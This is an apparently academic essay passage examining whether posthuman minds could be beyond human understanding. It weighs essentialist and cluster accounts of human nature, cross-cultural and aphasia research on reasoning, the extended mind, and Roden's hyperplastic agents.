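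On Oderberg's view, technology could not produce a superhuman species. A stronger or cleverer being would have more of what humans already have, and a difference of degree never changes a species. A being both superior to us and different in kind would have to lack a body, like an angel, or be God. He adds that even a person whose mind ran on silicon would need sense organs and some sort of body, and would still be human.

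Roden presents essentialism as the support for the idea of radical aliens, but Oderberg's essentialism suggests the opposite. He takes the human essence to be a capacity that every rational animal has. He thinks that if we couldn't translate Glog's language, the reasons would be technical and never a matter of principle. A human essence therefore need not put any mind beyond our understanding, and it may give us grounds for thinking that we could talk to non-human minds.

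Those grounds are weaker than they seem, because Oderberg counts "we might not be smart enough" as one of the technical reasons. Better microphones or dictionaries wouldn't remove that obstacle. Belonging to the same species, as Oderberg defines it, doesn't ensure that one member can understand another. The child who could never follow a long chess combination is as much a rational animal as the players who explained it to her.

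Oderberg's argument also does not address much of what interests Roden. It shows at most that no rational animal could be both superior to us and non-human, and Roden's posthumans need not be superior. People who replaced sentences with a medium of shifting images, for example, would not simply have more or less reason than we do. Oderberg would answer that abstract thought needs something like subjects and predicates, so these people would either still have a language or no longer reason. If they still had a language, they could be human by Oderberg's definition and posthuman by Roden's, because they would have left the Wide Human altogether. The two philosophers would then agree about the facts but disagree about the meaning of "human".

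### Clusters and common traits

Other philosophers have tried to keep the idea of human nature without an essence. The best-known attempt for species in general comes from Richard Boyd, who held that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that common causes tend to keep together. Humans typically walk upright, talk, have large brains and spend many years growing up. Interbreeding, shared ancestry and similar ways of developing help to explain why these traits go together. A person can lack any one of these traits and still be human. A review of Devitt's *Biological Essentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this pattern to a family resemblance, in which each member shares many features with most of the others but no feature belongs to all and only the members.

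According to Slater, Boyd's account became popular among philosophers of biology because they felt the failure of essentialism most keenly but still wanted biological categories to be real. Odenbaugh (2015), in *Human Nature, Anthropology, and the Problem of Variation*, applies the account to human nature and considers it flexible enough to escape Hull's criticisms. That flexibility also prevents it from supporting a necessary limit on what humans can understand. The cluster of human traits might include an inability to understand some alien, and every human so far might have it, but a person who lost it and kept most of the other traits would still be human.

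A defender of radical aliens could suggest that losing this inability might require changing so many other traits that anyone who came to understand the alien would no longer belong to the cluster. Boyd's account doesn't rule this out. But the limit would then depend on how much a person has to change to understand the alien, and the account gives no reason to think the change must be that large.

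Edouard Machery proposed a simpler theory, defining human nature as the set of properties that most humans have because of the evolution of their species. This includes walking on two legs but not speaking Portuguese, because most people don't speak Portuguese and those who do learned it from others. Critics have found both parts of the definition hard to apply. Menopause is unusual among mammals and seems important to any description of humans, but most humans don't go through it. And every trait depends on both genes and environment, so it is hard to say which traits people have because of evolution.

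These difficulties matter less here than the fact that Machery's definition allows someone to be fully human while lacking a trait that is part of human nature. Suppose that, because of how human brains evolved, 60 per cent of people could not follow an argument of more than ten steps. That inability would be part of human nature in Machery's sense, but the 40 per cent who could follow the argument would be just as human. Even if everyone had the inability, later evolution or something else could remove it, and people without it would still be human.

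This has already happened with a physical limit. Early humans generally lost the ability to digest milk as they grew up. According to research that Roden cites, dairy farming began around 10,000 BC and favoured genes that let adults drink milk. By Machery's definition, the inability was once part of human nature, yet the first adults who could drink milk comfortably were still human. An evolved limit on thought might be much harder to remove. But its evolutionary origin would not show that it was permanent, so neither Machery nor Boyd gives us a reason to say that there is something no human could ever understand.

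### Looking for the essence elsewhere

If biologists are right that no inner trait makes an organism human, then belonging to the species doesn't require any particular way of thinking. Thinking itself could still have necessary conditions. Being a parent, for example, requires having had a child, even though being human doesn't require being a parent. Similarly, reasoning may require the ability to notice a contradiction, even if being human doesn't require the ability to reason. The evidence about species has no bearing on whether reasoning requires this.

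A defender of essences can therefore locate the essence in rationality or personhood rather than in the species. Wennemann's distinction between biological and moral humanity allows for this. The girl who never understands a sentence would lack the essence despite belonging to our species, and a computer might have it. One problem is that the girl might then not count as a person. Most people would reject that conclusion, so the defender would have to find some other way to avoid it.

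Treating the essence as a condition on all reasoners also means that it doesn't show posthumans would be beyond our understanding. Posthumans that reason would share it, and it tells us little about any that don't.

The defender might look for a narrower kind, such as minds that think in sentences and can attend to only a few things at once. Such minds might well be unable to think some thoughts, and almost everyone alive has one. McGinn's limits are of this sort, because they apply to minds that form their concepts from perception and introspection. But membership in such a kind, unlike ancestry, need not be permanent. Illiterate people, by definition, cannot read a newspaper, but someone who learns to read stops being illiterate and remains human.

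## What human thinking shares, how it varies and how tools change it

Even if people don't have to think in a particular way to belong to the human species, all humans might still think alike in some respects. Those similarities would be part of human nature in the weak sense, and a shared limit could keep everyone now alive from understanding some future mind. Psychologists have looked for what people share by testing infants and comparing people who grew up in very different societies.

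### Infants and languages

Infants have had little time to learn from others, so their abilities are an obvious place to start looking for what human thinking shares. Some developmental psychologists credit them with "core knowledge", early systems that each deal with one subject, such as physical objects or other people. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) briefly reviews this research. Infants seem able to generalise from examples very early, but researchers disagree about whether infants use separate systems for different subjects or one general ability.

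The evidence on deduction is less consistent. Suppose a child knows that a toy is under one of two cups and sees that the left cup is empty. Some researchers argue that infants who can't yet speak can work out that the toy must be under the other cup. Others have found that children as old as two and a half fail simple problems of this kind. Perhaps children need some language before they can reason this way, or perhaps the tests require more self-control than toddlers have.

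Even if every infant in these studies had succeeded, we couldn't be sure that all humans share the ability. Kline, Shamsudheen and Broesch consider it a mistake to treat uniform results as evidence of universality, or to assume that any variation must come from culture.

Language seems a better candidate for a universal ability, since children in every society learn to speak or sign without formal lessons. Many researchers have inferred that humans are born with machinery specialised for learning language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, reply that large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, learn language without any such machinery. A learner with enough examples can evidently do without it, but these programs encounter vastly more language than any child does, so a child may still need it.

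Languages themselves also have features in common. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, discuss an analysis of 37 languages in which related words, such as "five" and "apples" in "Lana ate five apples", stood closer together than they would if the words of each sentence were shuffled. Sentences are harder to produce and understand when related words are far apart, so the pattern probably reflects a difficulty that all speakers share. When speakers of diverse languages describe an event with gestures, they also tend to follow the same order, showing who acted, then what was acted on, and finally the action.

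These patterns are good evidence of shared traits, but the traits are modest. For example, someone who loses track of a long sentence can write it down and reread it, so this limit is much less severe than one that would make another mind incomprehensible.

### Tests outside school

Most research on the human mind has involved a narrow range of people, from societies that researchers call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the rest of the world has about 87 per cent of the global population but supplies 5 to 8 per cent of participants in psychology and cognitive science studies.

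Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan drew attention to this problem in a 2010 survey of earlier research. One of their examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with an arrowhead at each end looks shorter than an equal line with an arrow's tail at each end. People from different cultures respond to it differently. The Long Now Foundation's *Whole Earth Psychology* presents the survey as showing that cognitive skills aren't hardwired into our brains at all.

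In *Beyond Newton*, Kroupin, Davis and Henrich insist that some features of the mind are universal, and they give low-level vision, including the detection of edges, as a well-established case. But they object that cognitive scientists routinely assume universality without checking. For example, they found that the word "culture" did not appear in either of two standard reviews of research on executive function, the set of abilities that people use to control their own behaviour, such as resisting a habit or switching to a new rule.

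Other supposed universals have failed when researchers tested them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Universals*, an international team compared 20 languages and found no single ranking of the senses by how easy they are to talk about. Western thinkers since Aristotle had assumed that people everywhere find sights and sounds easiest to talk about and smells hardest.

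In *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption about executive function by giving standard tasks to 283 children. One group lived in the United Kingdom. Another was made up of Tsimane children in Bolivia, who went to school but usually shared no language with their teachers. The other two groups came from closely related peoples in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola, and one had good schooling while the other had none.

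In one task, a child sorts cards by colour, then the experimenter asks her to sort the same cards by shape. British children can usually make the switch by age five. The table shows how the groups compared, with odds adjusted for age and sex.

| Group | Number of children | Mean age | Odds of switching, compared with the UK group | Children over 10 who did not switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 76 | 7.7 | – | none |
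| Kunene, schooled | 70 | 11.7 | 7.9 times lower | 1 of 41 |
| Tsimane, limited schooling | 73 | 10.6 | 42.9 times lower | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, unschooled | 64 | 9.7 | 61.4 times lower | 7 of 20 |

The odds make the differences look larger than they are. Odds are the number of children who switch for each one who does not, so they become very high when nearly everyone switches. If 98 per cent of one group and half of another switched, the odds would differ by a factor of 49. Most of the unschooled Kunene children over 10 switched, but a third did not, even though they were twice the age at which British children usually do.

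The groups also differed when they had to repeat a list of unrelated words. Only 7 of the 207 children outside the UK who understood the instructions could recall more than four words, compared with 27 of the 76 British children, who were the youngest group on average. Other research suggests that people can hold only about four items in working memory unless they use a technique such as silently repeating the list. Kroupin and colleagues suggest that people may learn such techniques only through particular experiences, such as schooling. In another task, children had two minutes to name members of a category, such as animals or foods. After adjustment for age and sex, British children named between 13 and 15 more than children in the other groups, but they may simply have known more words.

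The comparison doesn't prove that school caused the differences, because the children weren't randomly assigned to attend and the groups might have differed in nutrition, stress or genes. Critics have disputed the study, and *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2026) answers two of the published responses. But it is hard to believe that the unschooled children were generally less able to control their behaviour. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, and gather food and firewood for their families.

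An earlier study of adults supports the same caution. Michael Cole and John Gay asked unschooled Kpelle farmers in Liberia to sort cards that differed in shape, colour and number. All of them sorted the cards once, but 35 per cent didn't find a second way to sort them and 84 per cent didn't find a third, despite unlimited time and explanations. These were competent adults who had never had to re-sort cards for no particular purpose. Kroupin and colleagues also mention a less artificial test of flexible thinking on which mostly unschooled adults did better than schooled Westerners.

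These results matter for any claim about what humans cannot understand. For most of history nobody went to school, so the limit of about four words may once have applied to almost everyone. A psychologist who tested people all over the world at that time could have mistaken it for a fixed feature of the human mind.

### Exact numbers

Anyone can see that a flock of ninety sheep is larger than a flock of thirty, but distinguishing ninety sheep from ninety-one is much harder. Lupyan and colleagues report that people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society where others count. Very few people, if any, could invent such words, but children readily learn them along with the rest of their language.

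Number words let people remember exact quantities and pass them on. A shepherd without number words could still check whether all his sheep had returned. He could put a pebble in a bag as each sheep left the fold and take one out as each came back. If a pebble was left over at dusk, a sheep would be missing. He would have compared two quantities exactly without counting, just by matching pebbles with sheep. But he couldn't tell a neighbour in the next valley exactly how many sheep he owned without carrying the bag there, and if he lost the bag, he would have only a rough impression of a large flock.

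People who learn to count with words may not always need them. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the written symbol "9" serves as well as the word "nine". The brain's language areas do not respond when people do mathematics, and some people who have lost almost all their language can still calculate. Some deaf people who grew up with little or no access to language have also learned mathematics. So exact arithmetic seems to depend on a set of symbols, and words are just the set that most people learn first. This fits what Lupyan and colleagues report, since people could need number words to acquire an idea and then manage without them.

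A shepherd without numerals has a real limit, and everyone he knows may share it, but his daughter could overcome it by learning to count. Rats, by contrast, could never be taught to recognise prime numbers, according to Chomsky. The history of counting therefore gives us a reason not to assume that an idea is permanently beyond a whole population because they all lack it. However, we already know that humans can learn number words, whereas we don't know whether they could learn the concepts of a mind that doesn't yet exist.

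### Reasoning after the loss of language

Many philosophers and linguists have thought people reason in the language they speak. If they were right, language would shape everything humans can think, and minds that used another medium might be very hard for us to understand. One way to test this is to study people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage.

Kean and colleagues tested two people, S.A. and G.S., who had extensive damage to the language areas on the left side of the brain. Both found it very hard to tell who did what in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", and on several tests of grammar they scored no better than someone guessing. In one reasoning task, they saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 1, 2, 3 becoming 3, 2, 1, and had to work out the rule. S.A. solved 19 of 25 such problems and G.S. solved 39 of 40, both within the normal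 range. G.S. could also draw diagrams to illustrate his answers.

They did better still on a test in which they had to complete a pattern of shapes. S.A. got 25 out of 30 and G.S. got 26. These scores were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, better than at least 96 per cent of their peers. Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy volunteers as they reasoned. Discovering a rule produced a small response in the language areas, less than a quarter as strong as the response to reading sentences. Harder deductions produced no more activity there than easy ones.

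Two people are a small sample, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason without language. The aphasia has to be severe, because someone with a milder form might still be using language to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues describe other patients who could plan, find their way around, and work out what someone else believed.

Lupyan and colleagues doubt that language has so small a part in thought. They cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on nonverbal reasoning tests and had trouble attending to a single property, such as the colour shared by cherries and bricks. In other experiments, people learned categories more easily when the categories had names, and performed worse when a verbal task interfered with their use of language.

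Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages several neighbouring parts of the brain, so a patient can lose two abilities together even though neither depends on the other. They add that a verbal task may interfere with reasoning simply because it is difficult, so experimenters need to compare it with an equally difficult non-verbal task. The first reply is persuasive, because if G.S. can reason without language, other patients' poor reasoning must have some further cause. That reply doesn't explain why names make categories easier to learn, but nobody in this dispute denies that language can help.

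In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull defends the more radical position that language creates thoughts rather than merely expressing them, and that its main use, if it has one, is communication with oneself. He argues from aesthetics and from Chomsky's theory of grammar. A defender could say that patients such as G.S. have lost only the link between an inner language and the words they hear and speak. That is possible, but the defender would then need evidence of the inner language that is independent of the reasoning it is supposed to explain.

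The more serious difficulty is that the evidence from aphasia doesn't show whether thinking can develop without language, since S.A. and G.S. had used language for decades before they lost it. Deaf children whose families don't sign may go years with hardly any language. According to Lupyan and colleagues, such children struggle with tasks about space and about other people's beliefs. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that the deprivation is harmful and delays some kinds of reasoning, but note that people who have suffered it can still understand chains of causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. Children learn a lot through language, so it is hard to say how much of the harm comes from lacking sentences to think with and how much from missing what other people could have told them.

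Roden suggests that people who gave up sentences for a shared medium of images might also lose their propositional attitudes. This assumes that such thoughts need language. The aphasia studies make the loss less likely, at least for adults who learned to speak before they adopted the new medium. Their grandchildren, who might never have used a sentence, would be more like the deaf children without sign language, except that they would have a rich medium of their own.

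Human thoughts may still have a sentence-like structure. Some psychologists believe in a "language of thought", in which simple parts combine by rules, as words do in a sentence or instructions do in a computer program. G.S. could have such a language even though he can't understand English. Other psychologists think that people reason by building something like a model or picture of the situation, and the experiments do not show which theory is right. So sentence-like thought might be common to all humans, but at present this is too uncertain to define them by. Crows and octopuses also solve difficult problems without speech, whatever structure their thoughts have.

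### Long division on paper

People also think with objects outside their heads. To divide 7,398 by 6 on paper, you see that 6 goes into 7 once, write 1 and carry the remainder of 1 to the next digit, which makes 13. Six goes into 13 twice, again leaving 1, which makes 19 with the next digit. Six goes into 19 three times, leaving 1, which makes 18 with the last digit. Six goes into 18 three times, so the answer is 1,233. You never have to divide a number larger than 19, because the rest of the problem is written down.

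Andy Clark's claim that such writing is part of your thinking rests on a "parity principle" he proposed with the philosopher David Chalmers, which Roden quotes. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking inside the head, we should call it thinking too. People who divide in their heads have to remember the digits they have already found, and we count this as part of their reasoning. On this principle, we should also count the digits on your paper.

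This idea underlies Roden's argument that only natural laws and physical conditions necessarily limit human thought. If a mind includes its tools, people can change what it can think by changing the tools. For instance, a clerk who knew only Roman numerals could not have used the method above, because it depends on the place of each digit.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being coupled to a tool does not make the tool part of the mind. A bicycle's pedals move with the cyclist's legs but are not part of them. Defenders of the extended mind can answer that their case rests on what a tool does, not just on its connection to a thinker. Critics may then deny that notes on paper do the same job as memory, since you have to look at the paper and read it, whereas you don't usually have to look anywhere to remember your own name. The disagreement is partly about how alike two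 processes must be before we call both thinking, and it isn't clear that any fact settles that.

Most of Roden's inference doesn't depend on whether a tool is part of your mind or only something you use. You can divide 7,398 by 6 with pencil and paper either way. Likewise, if some future instrument allowed people to predict what a posthuman would do, or to explain how it worked, they would have that knowledge whichever view is right.

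The stronger claim, that tools are parts of minds, makes a difference only when the tool does the understanding. Suppose a device receives a posthuman's signals and works out the reasons for the posthuman's decisions, but can't present them in a form its owner can follow. If the device is part of the owner's mind, Roden could say that she understands the reasons, because part of her mind does. But she couldn't explain them to a friend or judge whether they were good. Calling the device part of her mind hardly changes her situation, so the claim is least convincing in the one case where it would help Roden.

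On either view, the fact that people can replace their tools shows that many limits can move, but not that all of them can. Paper can store any number of digits, but you still have to read them and know that 6 goes into 13 twice. Every tool has to deliver its results in a form its user can take in, and this may limit what the person and the tool can understand together. Roden could reply that technology might alter the user's brain as well, but that argument would rely on future implants rather than on what paper and numerals have already done.

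### How people and techniques changed each other

Katherine Hayles claims that technology helped make human beings what they are. The spread of genes for digesting milk supports this claim for the body, but it is harder to prove for thought. Roden mentions the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's hypothesis that early language gave an advantage to people who were good with symbols, so that evolution favoured brains suited to language. In Deacon's account, the limits of those brains in turn restricted which languages people could pass on to their children.

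The second half of this hypothesis, that languages adapted to human brains, has better support than the first, that brains adapted to language. Languages tend to keep related words close together, which suggests that they adapted to brains, and researchers can measure this tendency in languages spoken today. The first half is much harder to establish because brains don't fossilise. Fedorenko and colleagues note that several networks in the human brain expanded during evolution, including those for language, solving new problems and understanding other people. They think it more plausible that these networks grew in parallel than that one drove the rest, but they acknowledge that nobody knows.

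Clark and Roden disagree about what follows if Hayles and Deacon are right. Clark concludes that we should stop believing in a posthuman future. He argues that humans have always absorbed tools into their lives and thinking, so wiring people to clever machines would be one more step of the same kind. Roden concludes nearly the opposite, arguing that if our present ways of thinking developed partly through the use of earlier tools, a sufficiently different tool could change them fundamentally.

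Clark's inference is weaker than Roden's. People stayed human when they adopted writing and printing, but that doesn't mean they would stay human whatever they adopted. Roden claims only that a great change is possible, which the history of techniques supports.

### A common ability to learn

This evidence suggests that shared human nature consists mostly of starting points and abilities to learn. People everywhere seem to begin with much the same low-level vision and an ability to generalise from experience, and probably with a working memory that holds only a few items. They also learn from one another more than any other animal does. Their adult abilities depend heavily on what their society teaches, such as long division or the care of cattle.

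For this reason, Kroupin and colleagues recommend in *Beyond Newton* studying each feature of thought together with the surroundings in which it develops. For example, people who grow up with writing and are taught to read generally learn to do so, which makes reading more than a personal quirk even though it isn't universal. Claims about what humans can or can't understand should likewise state the conditions under which they hold. "Humans cannot remember more than four unrelated words" is false, but "people who have never learned a technique for remembering lists rarely recall more than four" may well be true.

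These shared traits belong to human nature only in the weak sense, but they may still matter a great deal when people first meet a very different mind. If nobody could understand it at first, we would not know whether people lacked the ability or only the training, and we could find out only by trying to teach them.

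## Agents that might resist interpretation

Teaching can overcome a failure to understand only if someone can put the lesson into a form people can learn and the lesson stays true long enough to be useful. Roden has imagined two kinds of agent that might not meet these conditions. One thinks in a continuous medium without symbols, so it might be impossible to put its thoughts into words. The other can rebuild any part of itself, so whatever an observer learned about its beliefs might be out of date within a minute.

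### Thinking without symbols

In his 2010 paper, Roden requires any system of symbols to have "finite differentiation", which means that a reader can tell which symbol each mark is. A digital thermometer meets this condition, because a nurse who sees 38.2 on the display knows that it isn't 38.3. A mercury thermometer with no scale fails it, because every height of the column stands for a different temperature, and however carefully the nurse measures the height, she can't rule out infinitely many slightly different ones. The continuous medium that Roden imagined would fail for the same reason.

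The computer scientist Bruce MacLennan, whom Roden's paper calls Brian, tried to describe how such a medium could work. Logic and ordinary computer programs are discrete formal systems, in which rules replace separate symbols with others, one step at a time. In *Continuous Formal Systems* (1995), MacLennan wrote that this model has had limited success in explaining the flexible and creative behaviour of many animals. He wanted to develop formal systems in which continuous structures change through continuous processes. Some AI systems already do part of their reasoning without words, but MacLennan proposed a general theory that would cover language, logic and knowledge.

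Refined thought probably requires a medium that can do more than depict things. Language lets people examine their own thinking because one sentence can contain another, as in "John believes that Lima is the capital of Peru". According to Roden, MacLennan's continuous images could do something similar, since one image can represent a program for transforming any other. For example, an image might represent the operation of darkening every edge. Thinkers could apply it to a picture of a bridge, or revise their own method by altering the image that represents it.

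Two engineers might plan a bridge in this medium. The shade at each point of their shared image could express how strained that part of the bridge is, how sure they are of this and how soon the part needs attention. The sentence "The left pier needs strengthening soon" would fit countless images that the engineers would treat as different thoughts. Someone could write down the shade of every point as a number, but a reader of those million numbers would hardly know what the engineers thought about the pier.

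Still, a continuous medium doesn't guarantee that thoughts will be hard to put into words. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that the evidence rules out Fodor's classical theory of a language of thought. He thinks it best supports the view that some of the brain's representations are structured like language but encode information non-digitally. If so, people already think in something other than discrete symbols, yet they can say much of what they think. Roden must therefore also assume that small differences between images affect their meaning in ways that sentences can't reproduce. He admits that the scenario relies on controversial ideas about minds and computation that may be wrong.

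Humans might understand even a thought that has no faithful translation. A blues singer bends a note by an amount that the printed score doesn't show, and her pupils learn it by ear. People might similarly learn to follow some of the engineers' images by looking at many of them and seeing what the engineers did next. They would fail if the important differences were too fine for human eyes, or if each image held more than a person could take in.

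The "bi-formatted" thinkers whom Roden proposed as interfaces could help in these cases. Unlike someone copying out a million figures, a person fluent in both sentences and images would know which differences mattered and could leave out the rest. Others could partly check her work by asking two mediators who had never met to describe the same image, then seeing whether the engineers behaved as both descriptions suggested. If a mediator said that an image had no rough equivalent in words, her listeners would at least know that they were missing something.

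Mediators would also affect whether the engineers counted as posthuman. In 2010, Roden wrote that this would depend on what political and personal engagement remained possible for people who didn't use the medium. If the engineers could still trade, vote and keep up friendships with everyone else through mediators, they would be humans with an unusual way of thinking.

### Agents that can rebuild themselves

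The engineers have plans and colleagues, so hardly anyone would deny they are agents. Roden's other example requires a much weaker notion of agency. If an agent had to answer to the norms of a community, as Wennemann and Brandom suppose, the example would be impossible by definition. Roden requires only some functional autonomy, which even a bacterium has, since it exploits its surroundings to survive. This notion may be too broad, since a candle flame also sustains itself by melting wax and drawing in air. Roden could exclude the flame by requiring an agent to find new ways of surviving when the old ones fail.

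Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, calls an agent "hyperplastic" if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its power to make more changes. He took the idea from Steve Omohundro's speculations in 2008 about the goals of intelligent robots. Humans are merely plastic, because they can change themselves only slowly and within limits. Roden's argument that nobody could interpret a hyperplastic agent runs roughly as follows:

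1. Every mental state is also a physical state, so a physical alteration can change what an agent believes and wants.
2. Nobody can reliably infer an agent's beliefs and desires from a physical description of it.
3. A hyperplastic agent can alter any part of its physical structure.
4. So it cannot tell which beliefs and desires an alteration will leave it with.
5. So it has no use for the concepts of belief and desire in predicting itself or others of its kind.
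6. Human observers would have no more success in predicting it with these concepts.
7. So humans could not interpret it by attributing beliefs and desires.

The first two premises come from anomalous monism, Davidson's theory of mind and body. He held that every mental event is a physical event, and that when one event causes another, a strict law covers them. But a law covers events only under certain descriptions. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that Justin has been murdered. A law of physics might connect these events if we describe them in terms of light and nerve cells, but no law connects blood in kitchens with beliefs about murder. Davidson's reason was that we decide what people believe by making the best overall sense of them, and we can always revise the decision. If Helen later mentioned that she had thought Justin had cut himself, we would stop attributing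 the belief about murder to her, even though the physical record of that evening had not changed.

Roden assumes this theory for the sake of the argument. He notes that a defender of reduction might not require laws connecting minds with brains, or might reply that other sciences can't be stated as sets of laws either. Anyone convinced by these replies can reject premise 2. The argument is awkward mainly for philosophers who agree with Davidson that physics can't replace our talk of reasons, because it suggests that some possible agents would find such talk useless. Roden calls this outcome "instrumental elimination". Attributing beliefs would no longer help anyone predict or understand these agents, but that doesn't imply that beliefs are unreal.

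### Forgetting the taste of milk

In Roden's example of an alteration, the taste of milk brings back an agent's unpleasant memories. A human might need hours of therapy to get rid of them. The hyperplastic agent finds the circuits that store the memories and cuts their links to the circuits that respond to the taste. It knows exactly what it has done in physical terms, since a signal no longer travels between the two sets of circuits.

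It is less clear what the agent will believe afterwards. It might remember being ill but no longer mind. It might remember the illness but forget that milk caused it, and so drink sour milk. Or it might think somebody else was ill. On Davidson's view, we can't tell from a diagram of its circuits which description is correct, because that depends on everything else the agent thinks and does.

A human patient can assume that the rest of her mind will stay much the same, and that she will keep each belief until she finds evidence against it. Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent can't assume this, because its next alteration to itself might remove a belief whatever the evidence. He concludes that the agent could not state in psychological terms what it wants its alterations to achieve, which he calls its "Agenda". For instance, it couldn't plan to stay fond of its friends, though it could plan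 to keep a signal below a certain strength.

The example partly undermines premise 2. To cut the right links, the agent must already know which circuits store the memories, and it could learn this only from some correlation between its physical and mental states. Roden could answer that locating a memory is easier than predicting all the effects of disconnecting it. That is plausible, but it makes the agent's ignorance a matter of degree.

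Davidson denied only that there are strict laws connecting the physical with the mental, and people often manage without strict laws. An anaesthetist knows roughly what dose will stop a patient from feeling pain. A hyperplastic agent might learn similar correlations from its own past alterations. Roden anticipates this objection and replies that rough correlations are reliable only for creatures whose basic design stays fairly constant, so what the agent learned in one phase might not hold in the next.

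This reply works only if the agent actually changes its basic design, and an agent that is free to change any part of its design may still leave most of it alone. It could alter one small part at a time, check the result and reverse any change it disliked. If it could build copies of itself, it could try the alteration on a copy first and question the copy. These precautions would not guarantee that it kept its beliefs, but humans have no guarantee either. A stroke could destroy a person's beliefs at any time, yet people still find it useful to know what they believe.

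Premise 6 is also doubtful, because a concept that is useless to an agent may still help an observer. Frogs have no use for the concept of belief, but Dennett's observer can use it to predict them. A hyperplastic agent might describe itself only in terms of signals and circuits, while a human neighbour noticed that it moved uphill before floods and saved fuel for the winter. She could attribute beliefs about the weather to it for as long as the relevant parts stayed the same. If it rebuilt them once a year, she would have to work out its beliefs again each time, and if it rebuilt them every second, she would not have time to work out any.

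The argument is therefore convincing for agents that change themselves thoroughly and faster than anyone can learn about them. Premise 2 still matters, because without it an observer with a good enough scanner could work out the agent's new beliefs after every alteration. But even such an agent would be comprehensible in some sense. Roden thinks hyperplastic agents would need "an entirely different idiom" to understand one another, in which they could infer their future states from physical facts. Humans with the right instruments might learn to do the same. They could then explain the agent's mechanism and predict its behaviour without knowing what, if anything, it believed.

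It isn't clear that hyperplastic agents are possible. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden describes hyperplasticity as an ideal limit and concedes that perhaps nothing in a world like ours comes close to it. One obstacle is that an agent needs some working part to carry out each alteration, and it may be unable to finish if it alters that part at the same time. It could avoid this by rebuilding one half of itself at a time, but an observer could then study the other half while it stayed fixed. Roden says he means the example to be "salutary not demonstrative", a fair warning that our ideas about agency may not apply far beyond our own surroundings. To refute bounded posthumanism, however, he would have to show that some technology could produce such an agent.

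### An agent that nobody could recognise

Hyperplastic agents also cause difficulties for Roden's notion of functional autonomy. An agent in his minimal sense maintains itself, and Roden asks what a hyperplastic agent would be maintaining. A mammal keeps its skin intact and its temperature within a few degrees, but a hyperplastic agent could change its temperature, its boundary and all its parts, as long as it kept the ability to go on changing. To an observer, it might look like a cloud, which also changes shape constantly but is not considered an agent.

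Roden presents the resulting paradox as an exchange between Scylla and Charybdis, two monsters from Greek myth. Scylla says that hyperplastics are agents that we couldn't recognise as agents, so the concept of agency must cover more than we can recognise. Charybdis finds this absurd because she doesn't see how a concept can cover something nobody can apply it to. In her view, an agent must be recognisable as one, so hyperplastics wouldn't be agents.

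Roden doubts that Charybdis can save a fixed concept of agency. "Recognisable" has to mean recognisable by someone, and nobody has specified what the recogniser must be like. The ideal interpreter had the same problem. Charybdis then implies only that agents are whatever we call agents, given our present practices. This helps little in thinking about a future in which humans and their practices may have disappeared.

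Scylla's view is less absurd than Charybdis suggests. A planet so far away that its light will never reach us is still a planet, although nobody on Earth could recognise it. We can say this because we know what makes something a planet, so Scylla needs a similar account of agency. She might say that a hyperplastic agent steers its changes so as to keep its power to change, whereas a cloud just drifts. But then an observer could in principle test for agency by putting obstacles in its way and seeing whether it got round them more often than chance would explain. If it did, the observer would have recognised an agent without interpreting it or attributing any beliefs to it, and this distinction removes much of the paradox. If Scylla can't offer any such account, she has no reason to call the thing an agent.

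Roden goes further and gives up the minimal notion of agency for a version of unbounded posthumanism in which the concept of an agent has no definite content. This is a serious problem, because he had relied on agency to distinguish posthumans from discarded phones. Roden accepts that this version no longer distinguishes the Wide Human from the posthuman either. It is then hard to say what he means by claiming that there could be posthumans.

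### Roden's change of mind about radical aliens

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden found no grounds for believing in radical aliens, since without a human essence there is no defined set of things that humans could never understand. By 2016 he had written that there might be radical aliens. He believed there were reasons to allow that some posthumans could be "effectively uninterpretable", but their independence from humans was not one of them. The philosopher Ray Brassier had pointed out that something can exist independently of minds and still be intelligible to them, and Roden thought the same was true of agents that act independently of humans.

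Hyperplastic agents, which Roden had discussed in *Posthuman Life* in 2014, could give us a reason to think that some future minds would resist interpretation. In the earlier essay, he argued that human nature doesn't prevent us from understanding non-human minds. But the obstacle to understanding a hyperplastic agent lies in the agent itself, and other hyperplastic agents would face it too. Denying that humans have an essence therefore doesn't remove the obstacle.

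Whether Roden's two positions are consistent depends on what he means by "effectively". He may mean "in practice", in which case they would be consistent, because the earlier essay already allowed that people might be unable to understand posthuman thought unless they had been through an equivalent alteration. But beings that were uninterpretable only in practice wouldn't be radical aliens.

Roden may instead mean that we couldn't interpret these posthumans by attributing beliefs and desires to them. This reading best fits his argument about hyperplastic agents, where he concludes that we could not understand them "without abandoning the conceptual framework" we use for ourselves. The two positions are again consistent, since we might adopt a different framework. But if the new framework let us understand hyperplastic agents, those agents wouldn't be radical aliens in the original sense either.

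The positions conflict only if Roden means that no human could understand these posthumans under any conditions. He could reply that he had said only that he saw no grounds for believing in radical aliens, and that he might since have found such grounds. But to define the set he had called undefined, he would have to specify what humans could become while remaining human, and imagining a strange new agent doesn't do that.

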